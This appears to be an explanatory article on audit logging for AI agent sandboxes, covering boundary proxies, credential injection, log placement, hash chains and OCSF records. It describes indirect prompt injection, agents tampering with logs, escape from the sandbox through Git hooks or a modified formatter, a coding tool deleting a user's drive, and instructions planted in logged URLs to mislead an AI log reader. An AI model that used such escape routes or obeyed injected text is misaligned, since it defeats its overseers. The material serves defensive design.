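# Host-side audit logs for AI agent sandboxes: recording credential use, connections and consent

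## Agent workspaces and the events that cross their boundary

Host-side audit logging records, from outside an AI agent's isolated environment, what happens at that environment's boundary. A coding agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a shell command or editing a file, and a runtime executes them until the task is finished. Many developers run such agents in a workspace, an isolated environment with the files, tools and permissions the agent needs to work for one user. Code in the workspace runs in a guest, usually a virtual machine or a container. The host is the machine or platform outside the guest that runs the guest and enforces its limits. A boundary proxy is a program between the guest and the internet that can allow or refuse connections, add credentials to them and ask the user for consent. The security timeline is the host's record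 of these events in time order.

### Why coding agents run in a guest

A coding agent has to execute code to do its job, for example when it installs packages, runs tests or writes throwaway scripts. Unless someone confines it, that code runs with all the permissions of the person who started the agent. On a typical developer's machine, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, this gives the agent access to API tokens in configuration files, SSH keys that open other systems, and proprietary source code. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action. NVIDIA's security testers warn that people get used to the prompts and approve risky actions without reading them, and Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* says the prompts soon become annoying. Running the agent in a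 guest virtual machine lets it work unattended, because a mistake there can destroy less.

Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code escape. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, and it starts in hundreds of milliseconds, according to Fedora Magazine. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes an agent product that runs each agent in its own microVM. Cloud platforms sell isolated workspaces for agents that run remotely, and Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes one built on containers.

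Some designs place the boundary elsewhere. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes an agent that runs commands in the user's existing environment, under restrictions enforced by the operating system, because many developers' laptops are hard to reproduce in a container. The default profile blocks all network access, so the agent cannot download dependencies. Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) describes a pattern where the agent runs outside the sandbox and only the code it executes runs inside. A boundary proxy becomes useful when code in the guest needs access to some but not all of the internet and some but not all of the user's accounts.

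### One request from the guest to an outside service

In an example from the documentation for Moat, an open-source tool that runs agents in containers, a command in the guest uses the program `curl` to ask GitHub for details of the current user. Neither the command nor the guest's environment variables contain a GitHub token, but a proxy adds the token on the way, so GitHub returns the user's name and account number. In other products, the guest holds a placeholder, a non-working string where a program expects a credential.

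The request first reaches the boundary proxy, which allows or blocks the connection. The proxy checks the request against the policy, the rules that set which destinations, methods and credentials a workspace may use. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, the proxy identifies the program that opened the connection, then queries a policy engine with the destination, the port and that program, according to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. If no rule matches, OpenShell blocks the connection and logs it.

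A rule can also depend on the content of a request. Web traffic is normally encrypted with TLS, so the proxy has to decrypt the request before it can apply such a rule. It ends the guest's encrypted connection itself, reads the method and path, and opens a second encrypted connection to the service. A policy can then permit some requests to GitHub and refuse others. In a demonstration from NVIDIA's introduction to OpenShell, a command in the guest tries to open an issue in a GitHub repository and gets the error `policy_denied`, along with the method and path that the policy did not permit.

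Sometimes the policy requires a consent decision, which is either the user's answer to a request for access or a standing rule applied on the user's behalf. NVIDIA's testers recommend asking by default about new network connections, with narrow lists of approved destinations to limit the number of questions. The question can come before the connection opens or later, when a request on a permitted connection would use a sensitive credential.

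The credential swap comes last, as the request leaves. NVIDIA's documentation for NemoClaw, an agent package built on OpenShell, describes a proxy that inserts the real credential by rewriting the authorization header or a segment of the path. Infisical documents a similar proxy for the user's own computer and notes that an operating-system sandbox has to separate the proxy from the agent, because both run on the same machine. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request, and its response returns by the same route. Moat's network trace shows the whole exchange on one line, with the time of day, the method (GET), the address, the status code (200) and the duration (89 milliseconds).

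Some traffic skips credential injection or avoids the proxy entirely. Docker sends outbound TCP traffic, which includes most web requests, through one of two kinds of proxy; both enforce the policy, but only one injects credentials. For SSH, the protocol for remote logins, Docker keeps the user's private keys on the host but by default lets any process in the guest ask the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the keys, to sign with them. This uses a credential without a swap, so a timeline built only from swaps would miss it. When a user shares a project folder directly with a Docker guest, the AI agent's edits appear on the host as soon as it writes them, with no network event.

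### Bromure Agentic Coding

Bromure Agentic Coding, developed by Renaud Deraison, is a desktop product of this kind for Apple computers. According to SourcePulse's *bromure*, a third-party summary of the project, the application runs the agent in a disposable Linux virtual machine. A proxy on the host intercepts traffic and keeps real cloud credentials out of the guest by supplying fake ones. SSH keys stay with an SSH agent on the host, and the guest gets only a socket through which it can request signatures. The user can also require consent, given by a click, before the host uses a sensitive credential.

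Bromure also has a session tracer that captures prompts, model completions, tool calls, shell commands and file edits for later review. These describe the agent's work inside the guest and overlap little with a security timeline, which has to record the signature requests, credential swaps and clicks.

### The threat model

The threat model treats all code in the guest as a single untrusted workload: the agent, its tools, the packages it installs and every program they start. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position, comparing the language model to the user in classic operating-system security, an untrusted actor whose actions the system must mediate. The paper studies general-purpose assistants and sets aside coding agents, which it considers more tightly controlled, but the analogy still fits a coding agent that reads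 text from strangers and then picks commands to run.

The first danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. NVIDIA's testers list repositories, pull requests, Git histories and responses from outside tools as possible sources of these instructions. An agent that reads the instructions may act for the attacker while it appears to work on the user's task.

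A malicious package can steal credentials without going through the model. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reports on codexui-android, a working tool whose published build copied the login tokens of OpenAI's Codex agent to an outside server. The malicious code did not appear in the tool's public source. Likhith (2026) describes a compromised release of Bitwarden's command-line password manager that searched for developer secrets and for the settings of specific AI coding tools.

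An agent can also exceed its instructions with no attacker present. Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers* recounts how Google's Antigravity coding tool deleted a user's entire drive.

For the design of a log, the cause matters less than what the code is able to do, which is the same in each case. Docker gives its agent administrator rights inside the virtual machine and relies on the machine's boundary to contain it. Code with those rights can read any file in the guest, rewrite any log, impersonate any other program and send any request to the proxy. If the sandbox works as designed, the code cannot read the real credential or alter the proxy.

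The agent can still use the credential. A request to delete a repository can carry the same placeholder as a request to read one, and if the policy allows both, the proxy will insert the real token in both. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), a report on a sandbox from Amazon's cloud division AWS, makes the general point that isolation limits which resources an agent can reach, but not how it uses them. Much of the misuse that a timeline must expose will therefore be permitted requests made for the wrong purpose.

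The model assumes that the host and the proxy are sound, but either assumption can fail. In AWS's companion post on Strands Box, Marc Brooker concedes that its interpreters and protocol interceptors add code that users must trust, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the policy. An agent can also get code to run outside the sandbox through shared files. Git hooks, for example, are scripts that Git runs automatically, such as at each commit. If the agent writes one into a shared folder, the user's next commit runs it on the host, and Docker warns that the usual listing of changes does not show these scripts. In a similar example from OpenAI, an agent alters a locally installed code formatter that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. Such code has the user's own rights on the host, where the log may be stored.

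### Four records of the same session

A session in a workspace can leave four records: the agent's transcript, the logs inside the guest, the security timeline, and the log of any outside service the workload contacted. Each lacks something that another contains.

The transcript is the sequence of messages among user, model and tools. In the assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, it typically contains the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, intermediate reasoning and the visible output, though settings determine how much of this the user sees. It is the natural place to look for the agent's task and for text that may have misled the agent, but it covers only the actions the agent declared. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes a tool that checks agents' tool calls against rules. In its example, an agent writes and runs a malicious program, and Prempti intercepts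 the commands that compile and start the program but nothing the program does afterward. NVIDIA's testers likewise report that once a subprocess takes over, the agent application has no visibility into it.

Logs kept inside the guest, such as shell histories, package managers' logs and traces of system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel), can record activity that never touches the network, including file changes and child processes. CNCF recommends kernel-level monitoring for the part that Prempti misses. But a workload with administrator rights can edit or delete logs inside the guest, so the absence of suspicious entries proves little after a compromise.

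The security timeline records connections, credential swaps, consent decisions and policy changes, but not activity that stays within the guest. A proxy outside a virtual machine also cannot easily identify which program made a request, because processes in the guest are invisible to the host. OpenShell can identify the program because its enforcement runs inside the sandbox. The newer edition of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor in each sandbox that starts the agent as a restricted child process and sends its logs to a gateway outside. This design leaves less separation between enforcement and the workload than an outside proxy does.

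An outside service's log can show what an account did there, such as which repository it changed and from which network address. It can also record requests made with a stolen credential from an attacker's machine, which never pass through the user's proxy. But it is a poor guide to which part of the user's setup sent a request. After a credential swap, GitHub receives the user's real token, so two workspaces that share the token may look identical.

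The codexui-android theft shows how evidence might be split across several records. If the package had run in a guest, the transcript might contain only the command that installed or started it. A guest log might show that the package read the token file. The timeline would contain an attempted connection to an unfamiliar server whose name imitated that of Sentry, a legitimate error-tracking service. OpenAI's records might show the attacker's later use of the tokens. If the file had held placeholders instead of real tokens, the attacker would have had no tokens to use.

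### Fields common to every record

Control AU-3 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets an established minimum for the content of a single audit record. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces the control's six required elements and places it in NIST's "Low" baseline, the least demanding of the three. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* adds guidance on the kind of data that can satisfy each element. The following example applies the elements to the credential swap in the GitHub request, using illustrative values.

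| AU-3 element | Kind of data in the guidance | Example for the GitHub request |
|---|---|---|
| What type of event occurred | Event description | Credential swap |
| When it occurred | Time stamp | Date, time and time zone |
| Where it occurred | Source and destination addresses | The guest's network address; `api.github.com` |
| Source of the event | User or process identifier | The boundary proxy, acting on a request from the guest |
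| Outcome | Success or failure | Token inserted and request forwarded |
| Identity of those involved | User or process identifier, file names | The workspace's owner; the token's label, never its value |

Moat's one-line trace shows the event, the time of day, the destination and the outcome. It omits whose request it was and which credential the proxy used. A user who has just run a single command can remember both, but a log that accumulates for months across several agents should include them.

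Logs for agent workspaces also need a workspace ID and a session ID, which AU-3 does not list. The workspace ID distinguishes guests that share a host and perhaps a token. The host should assign it from the network link on which the traffic arrives, because a workload could forge any label it supplied. The session ID is needed because workspaces outlast single runs. Docker's guests keep their files across restarts, and Cloudflare's sleep when idle and wake under the same name. A package installed on Monday may first make a harmful request on Thursday. The workspace ID links the two events, and the session ID identifies the run that made the request.

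A sequence number, which rises by one with each record, shows the order of events even when two have the same time stamp or someone resets the clock. A gap in the numbers also points to a missing record. Strands Box, for example, lets a user set a rule that blocks outbound web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data. To check whether the rule worked, an investigator has to know whether a request came before or after the agent read the file.

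Each record should include the version of the policy that the proxy applied. Without it, nobody can tell whether a strange connection got through because the policy allowed it or because the proxy failed. Looking up the policy by date is not enough, because OpenShell can change its network policy while a sandbox runs, and if an update fails to arrive, the supervisor keeps using the last configuration that worked. The newest policy on file may then differ from the one that the proxy applied.

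The correlation ID joins all records that arise from one request. The GitHub example could produce a connection decision, a question to the user, an answer some minutes later, a credential swap and a final status, all while the same workspace is making other requests to GitHub. Timestamps alone would not reliably show which records belong to which request. The proxy should generate the ID itself, for the same reason that the host assigns the workspace ID. But an ID that exists only on the host does not appear in the agent's transcript, so an investigator still has to match times, destinations and commands by hand to connect a swap with the tool call behind it.

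## Why the log is written outside the guest, and how tampering shows

An intruder with administrator rights in the guest can edit the logs there. *ReVirt*, by Dunlap, King and colleagues, calls it ironic that the loggers of the time worked best while the kernel was sound, since audit logs are meant to help after a compromise. A log kept in the guest may also lack a detail an investigator needs, because nobody can predict which details will matter.

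### The case for an outside logger

In the early 2000s, as virtual machines came back into use on ordinary computers, researchers proposed running the whole operating system in a guest and putting the logger underneath it, in the virtual machine monitor. The monitor, also called a hypervisor, is the program that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. An intruder who gains full rights in the guest, or even replaces its operating system, still cannot reach the logger, because the logger's security depends only on the monitor.

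This argument works if the monitor is harder to break than an operating system. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (February 2003) gives several reasons to expect that. A monitor has a narrow, well-specified interface to its guests, and it has to isolate them but not manage sharing between them. It can also be small, and the paper cites two research monitors of about 30,000 lines each. But the paper warns that a monitor running on top of an ordinary host system inherits that system's weaknesses, and it suggests disabling the host's network software where possible. A boundary proxy cannot do that, because it has to handle network traffic. It also parses complicated input from the guest and holds the real credentials, so there is less reason to trust it than a bare monitor.

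Garfinkel and Rosenblum compared three places to run an intrusion detector, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. A detector inside the computer can observe its activity in detail, but an attacker who compromises the operating system can compromise the detector too. A detector on the network survives such an attack but can observe only traffic, which an attacker can shape to hide its effect. A detector in the monitor is as well isolated as one on the network and can also inspect the guest's memory, processor and devices.

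A boundary proxy has roughly the same view of traffic as a network detector, but it fails more safely. According to Garfinkel and Rosenblum, when a network detector crashes or is overloaded, traffic usually keeps flowing unobserved. A proxy that is the guest's only route to the internet has to relay every connection, so if it crashes, the traffic stops.

Moving the logger outside the guest protects the entries, but designers still have to choose what to record. One early proposal was to record enough to replay the guest's entire execution. The logger saves a starting state and then only the events that the guest's own code cannot reproduce, mainly outside input and the exact moment of each interrupt. Investigators can later rerun the session to answer questions nobody had thought of at the time. Incoming network data would make up most of this log. A security timeline is much smaller because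 it covers only selected events at one boundary.

### Inferring meaning from bytes

A disadvantage of monitoring from outside the guest is that the raw data has to be interpreted. A monitor has access to memory pages, registers and disk blocks, while an investigator wants to know about files, users and programs. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap. Livewire, Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, interpreted the data using knowledge of how the guest's kernel arranges it.

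An intruder can mislead a checking program by changing the arrangement it relies on. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe attackers who did this to programs that check the kernel's system call table, which lists where the kernel can find the code for each request from a program. The attackers left the table intact but made the kernel use a different one, so the checkers kept inspecting a table that no longer had any effect.

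The gap is narrower for a boundary proxy because network protocols are public and work the same way on every operating system. Once the proxy has decrypted a request, it can read the host name, method and path without any information about the guest's kernel. But those fields describe only part of what a request does. When a program in the guest runs `git push` over HTTPS, for example, the proxy receives a POST request whose path contains the repository's name and ends in `git-receive-pack`. The changes follow in a compressed bundle. The proxy can record the push and its size, but to check whether the push published a password, it would have to unpack the bundle, which may refer to earlier files that never passed through the proxy. If the workload encrypts data itself before sending it, the proxy can record little more than the destination, the time and the size.

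### What survives at each level of compromise

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* describes a reference design for companies that give developers managed agent workspaces. The agent works in a virtual machine, and OpenShell adds a sandbox inside it. NVIDIA treats the machine's operating system as "partially trusted": administrators harden, patch and monitor it but do not assume it is unbreakable. The first two columns below summarize which controls NVIDIA says remain after progressively deeper break-ins, with its sandbox controls in place. The last column applies the placement argument to the logs.

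| Level of compromise | Controls that remain | Consequence for the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, for example through prompt injection | Network allowlist, human review of writes, sandbox policy, credential proxy | The outside log is safe; an inside log is safe only if the agent's tools cannot write to it |
| Process, through an exploit without administrator rights | Network allowlist, limits on processes and system calls, credential proxy | The same, with file permissions as the main protection for an inside log |
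| Root in the guest, through a kernel flaw | Detection of unusual traffic, a kill switch, a fresh machine image, revocation of the user's login | The attacker can rewrite an inside log, including old entries; the outside log is safe |
| Hypervisor or control plane | None in this design; NVIDIA leaves this level to the infrastructure provider | The attacker can rewrite both logs, but not copies held elsewhere |

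A log kept inside the guest can fail at the first of these levels. Pirch and colleagues tried to tamper with the log files of four assistants by sending messages to the agent, and succeeded with three, including NemoClaw, despite its sandbox. They found that most agents keep a simple JSON log that a malicious tool can overwrite, so an attacker does not need a kernel flaw to alter it.

Root access in the guest also puts OpenShell at risk, because in this design it runs on the same virtual machine. NVIDIA therefore plans for two independent event streams, one from the platform outside the machine and one from the sandbox runtime inside it. If comparing them shows a connection in the outer stream that is missing from the inner one, either the inner logger lost a record or someone disabled logging.

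Root in the virtual machine may also be able to reach the credential proxy. NVIDIA says only that operators can host the proxy so that root access to the machine does not expose its secrets, and it lists hosting outside the machine as a feature of its profile for regulated industries. Anyone assessing a workspace product has to check whether the proxy and its log run inside or outside the virtual machine.

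On a personal computer, an attacker may be able to change the log without breaking the hypervisor, because any program running under the user's account can often edit it. Files that the workload writes may also affect the host later without causing any event at the boundary. Some hardware could move the record further away. NVIDIA mentions network cards with their own processors as an optional future place for the firewall, which would separate it from the host's main processor. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a workload from the host, would not stop a host from falsifying its own log.

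### The change in OpenShell's log location

OpenShell's documentation shows that the log's location changed within a few months. The May 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* describes log files inside the sandbox, under `/var/log/`, and lists the sandbox's filesystem as one way to read them. OpenShell also sent log lines to its command-line program, so the files were not the only copy. But any safeguard that kept the agent from editing the files had to work in the same environment as the agent.

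By November 2026, NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* places the log files at the same path but with the supervisor, which enforces the policy, in a filesystem separate from the workload's. The command that runs programs in the sandbox cannot read them. The supervisor also writes its records to its error output, where the container platform can collect them.

The separation is incomplete because events from the sandbox runtime, unlike those from the supervisor, still go to the workload container's logs. The supervisor's files are also temporary. Docker and Podman keep them in memory, and Kubernetes deletes them with the supervisor's pod, the group of containers that includes the supervisor. An operator who wants to keep the records has to copy them out.

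The new location protects the records from a workload that gains root in its own container. But if that container shares a virtual machine with the supervisor's container, an attacker with root on the virtual machine can reach both filesystems, and only copies that have already left the machine are safe.

### Text that the workload puts in the log

A workload can choose some of the log's contents even if it cannot edit the log. The records in OpenShell's documentation contain the program's path, the host name and the full web address, and the newer JSON format can include the command line. Software in the guest chooses all of these. The proxy supplies the time, the decision and the name of the rule it applied, so those fields are reliable as long as the proxy is.

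When the proxy refuses a connection, it logs the requested host name along with the refusal. A workload with no network access can therefore still write text to the log by asking to connect to a name of its choice. A host name can have up to 253 characters, and a web address can be much longer. An attacker could request an address that ends in `?note=approved-by-security-team`, hoping that a hurried reader will mistake the note for part of the proxy's decision.

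An AI system that reads the log may be easier to mislead. NVIDIA designed OpenShell's short log format for both people and agents to scan quickly, so prompt injection through the log is a realistic risk. For example, a logged web address might contain an instruction to treat the preceding records as a test. If the AI system can also change the policy or answer consent requests, the workload can influence the host indirectly.

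Encoding the log as JSON prevents some of these tricks. In a plain text log, a command that contains a line break can start what looks like a new record. JSON writes the line break as `\n` inside the field, so the forged record stays visibly part of the command. JSON does not prevent a command from including text meant to persuade the log's reader.

Identifiers need similar care. OpenShell's supervisor assigns its own ID to every web request it inspects and removes any value the workload supplied in the same header. If the workload sends a trace ID, which monitoring tools use to follow a request through several programs, the supervisor keeps it only as a link marked untrusted. The gateway, which manages the sandboxes, is less strict. Its records can take on a caller's trace ID before the caller has logged in, and NVIDIA advises operators to treat these IDs as hints.

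Garfinkel and Rosenblum's general rule was to treat all information from the guest as tainted. They gave the example of an intruder who links a list in the guest's memory back to itself, so that a program reading the list from outside never reaches the end. In Livewire, the component that interpreted the guest's memory ran as a separate process with few privileges, and the rest of the system could kill and restart it. A log viewer can apply the same rule by displaying the workload's text separately from the proxy's own fields. An AI that reads the log should have no power to change the policy or grant access.

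### Hash chains

Writing the log outside the guest keeps the workload away from it, so cryptography adds little against an attacker confined to the guest. It becomes useful when the log file itself can be changed, for example by malware on the host, an administrator, or a user who wants to hide a mistake. It cannot prevent changes, but it can make them detectable.

The basic tool is a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same value. A hash chain applies the function to each record together with the previous hash:

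hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h₀. Because each hash depends on the one before it, h₅ depends on all the first five records.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example replaces H with simple arithmetic. Each record is represented by a number. Starting from 0, we get each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the record's number, and keeping the remainder after division by 101. Someone then changes the third record so that a request to delete a repository looks like a request to read it, which changes the record's number from 30 to 31.

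| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start of policy version 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Connection to `api.github.com` | 45 | 28 | 28 |
| 3. Token inserted in a DELETE request (changed to GET) | 30 (changed to 31) | 24 | 25 |
| 4. Response with status 204 | 88 | 54 | 61 |
| 5. End of connection | 21 | 96 | 44 |

If the attacker changes only the record, a checker calculates 25 for the third hash but finds 24 in the file, which shows that something is wrong. If the attacker also replaces the 24 with 25, the checker calculates 61 for the fourth hash but finds 54. To hide the change, the attacker has to replace every later hash as well, ending with 44.

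The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who controls the program that writes the log, or just the file, can alter a record and rebuild the chain from that point. The new chain will be consistent, so only someone who saved the original final value, 96, where the attacker could not reach it will notice the change. When the log is already on the host, a chain with no outside copy can reveal disk damage, records missing from the middle and careless edits, but not a competent forgery.

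Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the attacker deletes the fourth and fifth records with their hashes, the first three still form a valid chain. A saved copy of the fifth hash would reveal the loss. The logger can also add a record at regular intervals and another at the end of each session, so a log that stops early looks suspicious.

The last entry is similarly vulnerable when each entry contains only the hash of the one before it, because no later entry contains the last entry's hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test in which entries were edited and deleted at ten positions in such a chain. The verifier detected the changes at nine positions but missed those to the final entry.

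The logger signs the hashes with a private key, which makes the log harder to forge for anyone without that key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention a draft internet standard for agent logs that combines a SHA-256 chain with optional signatures. A signature protects a copy of the log held by someone else, because that person cannot alter it and sign it again. It offers much less protection on the host if the private key is stored there, since an attacker who takes over the host can rebuild the chain and sign it.

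### Forward integrity

The logger can keep changing its key and destroy the old ones. In a simple version, it uses key kᵢ to calculate an authentication code for record i. Nobody can produce this short value without the key. The logger then derives the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and erases kᵢ. A trusted person or machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can derive all the others to check the log.

Suppose an attacker takes over the host after the fifth record, when the host holds only k₆. To change the third record without detection, the attacker would need k₃, but cannot practically reverse the hash function to get it. The attacker can delete the fourth and fifth records but cannot write a valid replacement for either, so the shortened log cannot be validly continued. From the sixth record onward, the attacker has the right keys and can write anything.

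Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property in 1997 and called it forward integrity. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) designed a method that needs little computation to protect sensitive logs on machines that an attacker might capture. The attacker cannot modify or destroy entries from before the capture without detection. The attacker also cannot read them, which matters for a log of someone's connections and accounts.

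If an attacker breaks into the host that holds the log, changing keys protect the entries written before the break-in, while a plain hash chain protects none of them. This works only if the first key is stored somewhere else, because an attacker who finds it can derive all the later ones. The logger must also erase every copy of the old keys, and a personal computer may keep copies in automatic backups, disk snapshots or swap files.

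### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking one record in a hash chain can take a lot of work. To show that the first of a million records belongs to the chain that ends in a particular hash, someone has to supply the other 999,999 records and recalculate the chain's hashes. An outsider checking the first record may also have no right to see the others.

To build a Merkle tree, the logger hashes each record, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one value, the root, is left. For a log of eight records, the proof that the third one is present needs only three other hashes: the hash of the fourth record, the combined hash of the first and second, and the combined hash of the fifth to the eighth. The checker combines them in order with the hash of the third record and compares the result with the known root.

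Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A tree of 20 levels can hold 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of a million needs at most 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes up at most 640 bytes.

A checker will also want to know that the logger has only added to the old records as the log grows. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, USENIX Security 2009) assumes that nobody trusts the logger. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that a given event is still present and that the current log is consistent with what the logger showed in the past.

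For the second proof, suppose a log grows from four records to eight. The old root, which covers the first four records, is the hash of the new tree's left half. The logger supplies the combined hash of the four new records, and the auditor hashes the saved old root together with it. If the result equals the new root, the first four records have not changed. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

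A Merkle tree makes outside checking practical, because a colleague or an auditor can keep one 32-byte root and later verify a single record without receiving the rest of the log. When the host holds the log, the tree is no harder to forge than a chain, since whoever controls the host can rebuild it and calculate a new root. Crosby and Wallach therefore stress the importance of auditing. The auditor has to save roots before the logger turns dishonest, and nobody knows when that will happen.

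### Anchoring in Agent Flight Recorder

Storing a root outside the host's control is called anchoring. Agent Flight Recorder, a research prototype from Bindschaedler and colleagues, combines these techniques in a log for AI agents. It intercepts each tool call and records the proposed action, the policy decision, any human approval, the command that actually ran and its effects. The record also identifies the sources and code involved and, when one agent delegates work to another, the delegating agent.

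The recorder first converts each event into a standard sequence of bytes. JSON allows several spellings of the same data, for example with the fields in a different order, and each spelling would have a different hash. The recorder avoids this with a fixed form of CBOR, a compact binary format. It then links the records in a hash chain and groups them into batches, called epochs, with a Merkle tree for each. In the main tests, an epoch contained 100 events. The recorder also chains the epochs together:

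Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of the tree for epoch t, and the system publishes the value Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. If someone deletes an entire epoch, the next published value will not match. Event contents stay off the blockchain, and by default the recorder encrypts them in separate storage.

Anchoring the log to a published root protects against a dishonest operator who keeps two versions of the history and shows one to a customer and the other to an investigator. Each version would pass every internal check, so neither reader could detect the problem from one copy alone. If both readers compare their versions with the same published root, at most one version will match.

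A blockchain is one possible witness. Alternatives include sending signed summaries to another party, submitting roots to a public transparency log, or asking a timestamping service to certify them. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an organisation's internal audits. A transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who have already agreed on an auditor. The researchers recommend a public blockchain for disputes in which the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust.

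That reasoning suggests that a person with an agent on a laptop could have the host send its latest root at regular intervals to an account that the host can add to but not edit. The saved roots would be enough to expose a later rewriting of the timeline. The user also needs a backup of the log, because a root cannot restore a lost record.

An attacker who takes over the host can rewrite any records the system has not yet anchored, so the interval between anchors limits how much history is exposed. At one event per second, an epoch of 100 events exposes up to 100 seconds of records, and an epoch of 1,000 exposes up to about 17 minutes. Shorter intervals require more anchors and therefore higher fees. An operator can also delay an anchor deliberately, so someone has to watch for gaps in the schedule.

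Agent Flight Recorder records tool calls, so it misses what a transcript misses, such as connections that an installed package opens on its own. A boundary proxy could use the same chain and anchors to protect its own, more complete record of the network traffic.

Neither design can prove that the account is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder is not guaranteed to receive every event, and that the log alone cannot reveal an event suppressed within an epoch. They suggest running the recorder's gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, which would make a bypass harder, but they have not built this. If the recorder never receives an event, or drops it before hashing it, the remaining records still form a valid chain with a valid root.

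## Records of allowed and denied connections

Hash chains and anchors protect only what the proxy recorded. For a network connection, an investigator needs to know which program tried to reach which destination, whether the proxy allowed it, and which rule or check decided that. OpenShell's documentation gives one example each of an allowed and a denied connection.

### Two OpenShell records

In both examples, the program `curl` tries to reach GitHub over HTTPS. The main fields below come from the JSON records that NVIDIA publishes, with the times converted from milliseconds since 1970.

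| Field | Allowed connection | Denied connection |
|---|---|---|
| Class and activity | Network Activity (4001), Open | Network Activity (4001), Open |
| Time | 1 April 2026, 03:28:58 UTC | 14 October 2026, 16:42:05 UTC |
| Calling program | `/usr/bin/curl`, process 57 | `/usr/bin/curl`, process 2187 |
| Command line | Absent | `curl https://github.com` |
| Destination name and port | `api.github.com`, 443 | `github.com`, 443 |
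| Resolved address | Absent | 198.18.0.2 |
| Action | Allowed | Denied |
| Disposition | Allowed | Blocked |
| Severity | Informational | Medium |
| Matching rule | `github_api` | Absent |
| Reason | Absent | `transparent_tcp_policy_denied` |
| Sandbox | Absent | `docs-deny`, with a unique ID |

The record identifies the calling program by its file path and process ID, the number that the operating system gives a running program. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell stores a SHA-256 hash of an authorized program when it first observes the program running, and refuses later connections if the hash has changed. After that point, a malicious package cannot connect by replacing `curl` with its own code. But the package can run the real `curl`, and the record will look the same as if the agent had run it. An interpreter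 such as Python is even harder to judge because its path is the same for every script. The command line would help distinguish scripts, but the workload chooses that text, and OpenShell never uses it to authorize access.

The record identifies the destination by the name the program requested and sometimes also by the address that name resolved to. Having both helps an investigator, because one address can serve many websites and a name can resolve to different addresses on different days. However, the address in the denied record is of little use because it belongs to a range reserved for network tests, so it is probably a placeholder for GitHub's real address. Searching a log full of such placeholders for known malicious addresses would find nothing.

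The action is the decision, and the disposition is what happened to the traffic. They normally agree, but the cases where they differ are important under audit-only enforcement. The rule is the name the policy's author gave to the matching entry. In the allowed record, the rule has the type `opa`, after Open Policy Agent, the engine that evaluates the rules. The denied record has no rule because none applied, so only the reason explains the outcome.

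Neither record includes the policy version. When OpenShell loads a policy, it writes a separate event with the policy's hash, so an investigator has to look back for the last such event before the connection.

### OCSF classes

Both records follow the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a public standard for the fields of security events, so a company that collects logs from many products can search all of them for the same field names. OCSF assigns each event to a numbered class. Network Activity (class 4001) covers connections, and HTTP Activity (class 4002) covers individual web requests. A type number combines the class with the activity, so type 400101 is class 4001 with activity 1, the opening of a connection.

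The short log format that NVIDIA documents records an allowed connection on one line. The line starts with `NET:OPEN`, which gives the class and activity, and then lists the severity, the action, the program with its process ID, the destination and the matching rule.

Some connection-related events fall outside classes 4001 and 4002. According to NVIDIA, SSH connections have their own class, 4007, and suspicious patterns such as an attempt to bypass the proxy can produce a Detection Finding, class 2004. If the proxy fails before it has identified a destination, the event goes into the general class 0, so a search limited to network and HTTP records would miss it.

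Developers can disagree about which OCSF class an event belongs in. For example, agentkernel, a tool that runs coding agents in microVMs, aligns its policy decisions with OCSF's authorization class, 3003, according to its source code on docs.rs (*agentkernel 0.18.1*). Field names can also change between versions. OpenShell moved the sandbox's identity from `container` to `device.container` to conform to OCSF 1.8.0, so a saved search that uses the old name will find no new records.

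### Why the reason for a denial matters

A user who finds a denial has to decide whether to ignore it, change the policy or investigate. OpenShell's documentation includes three denials that call for different responses, although all three have medium severity.

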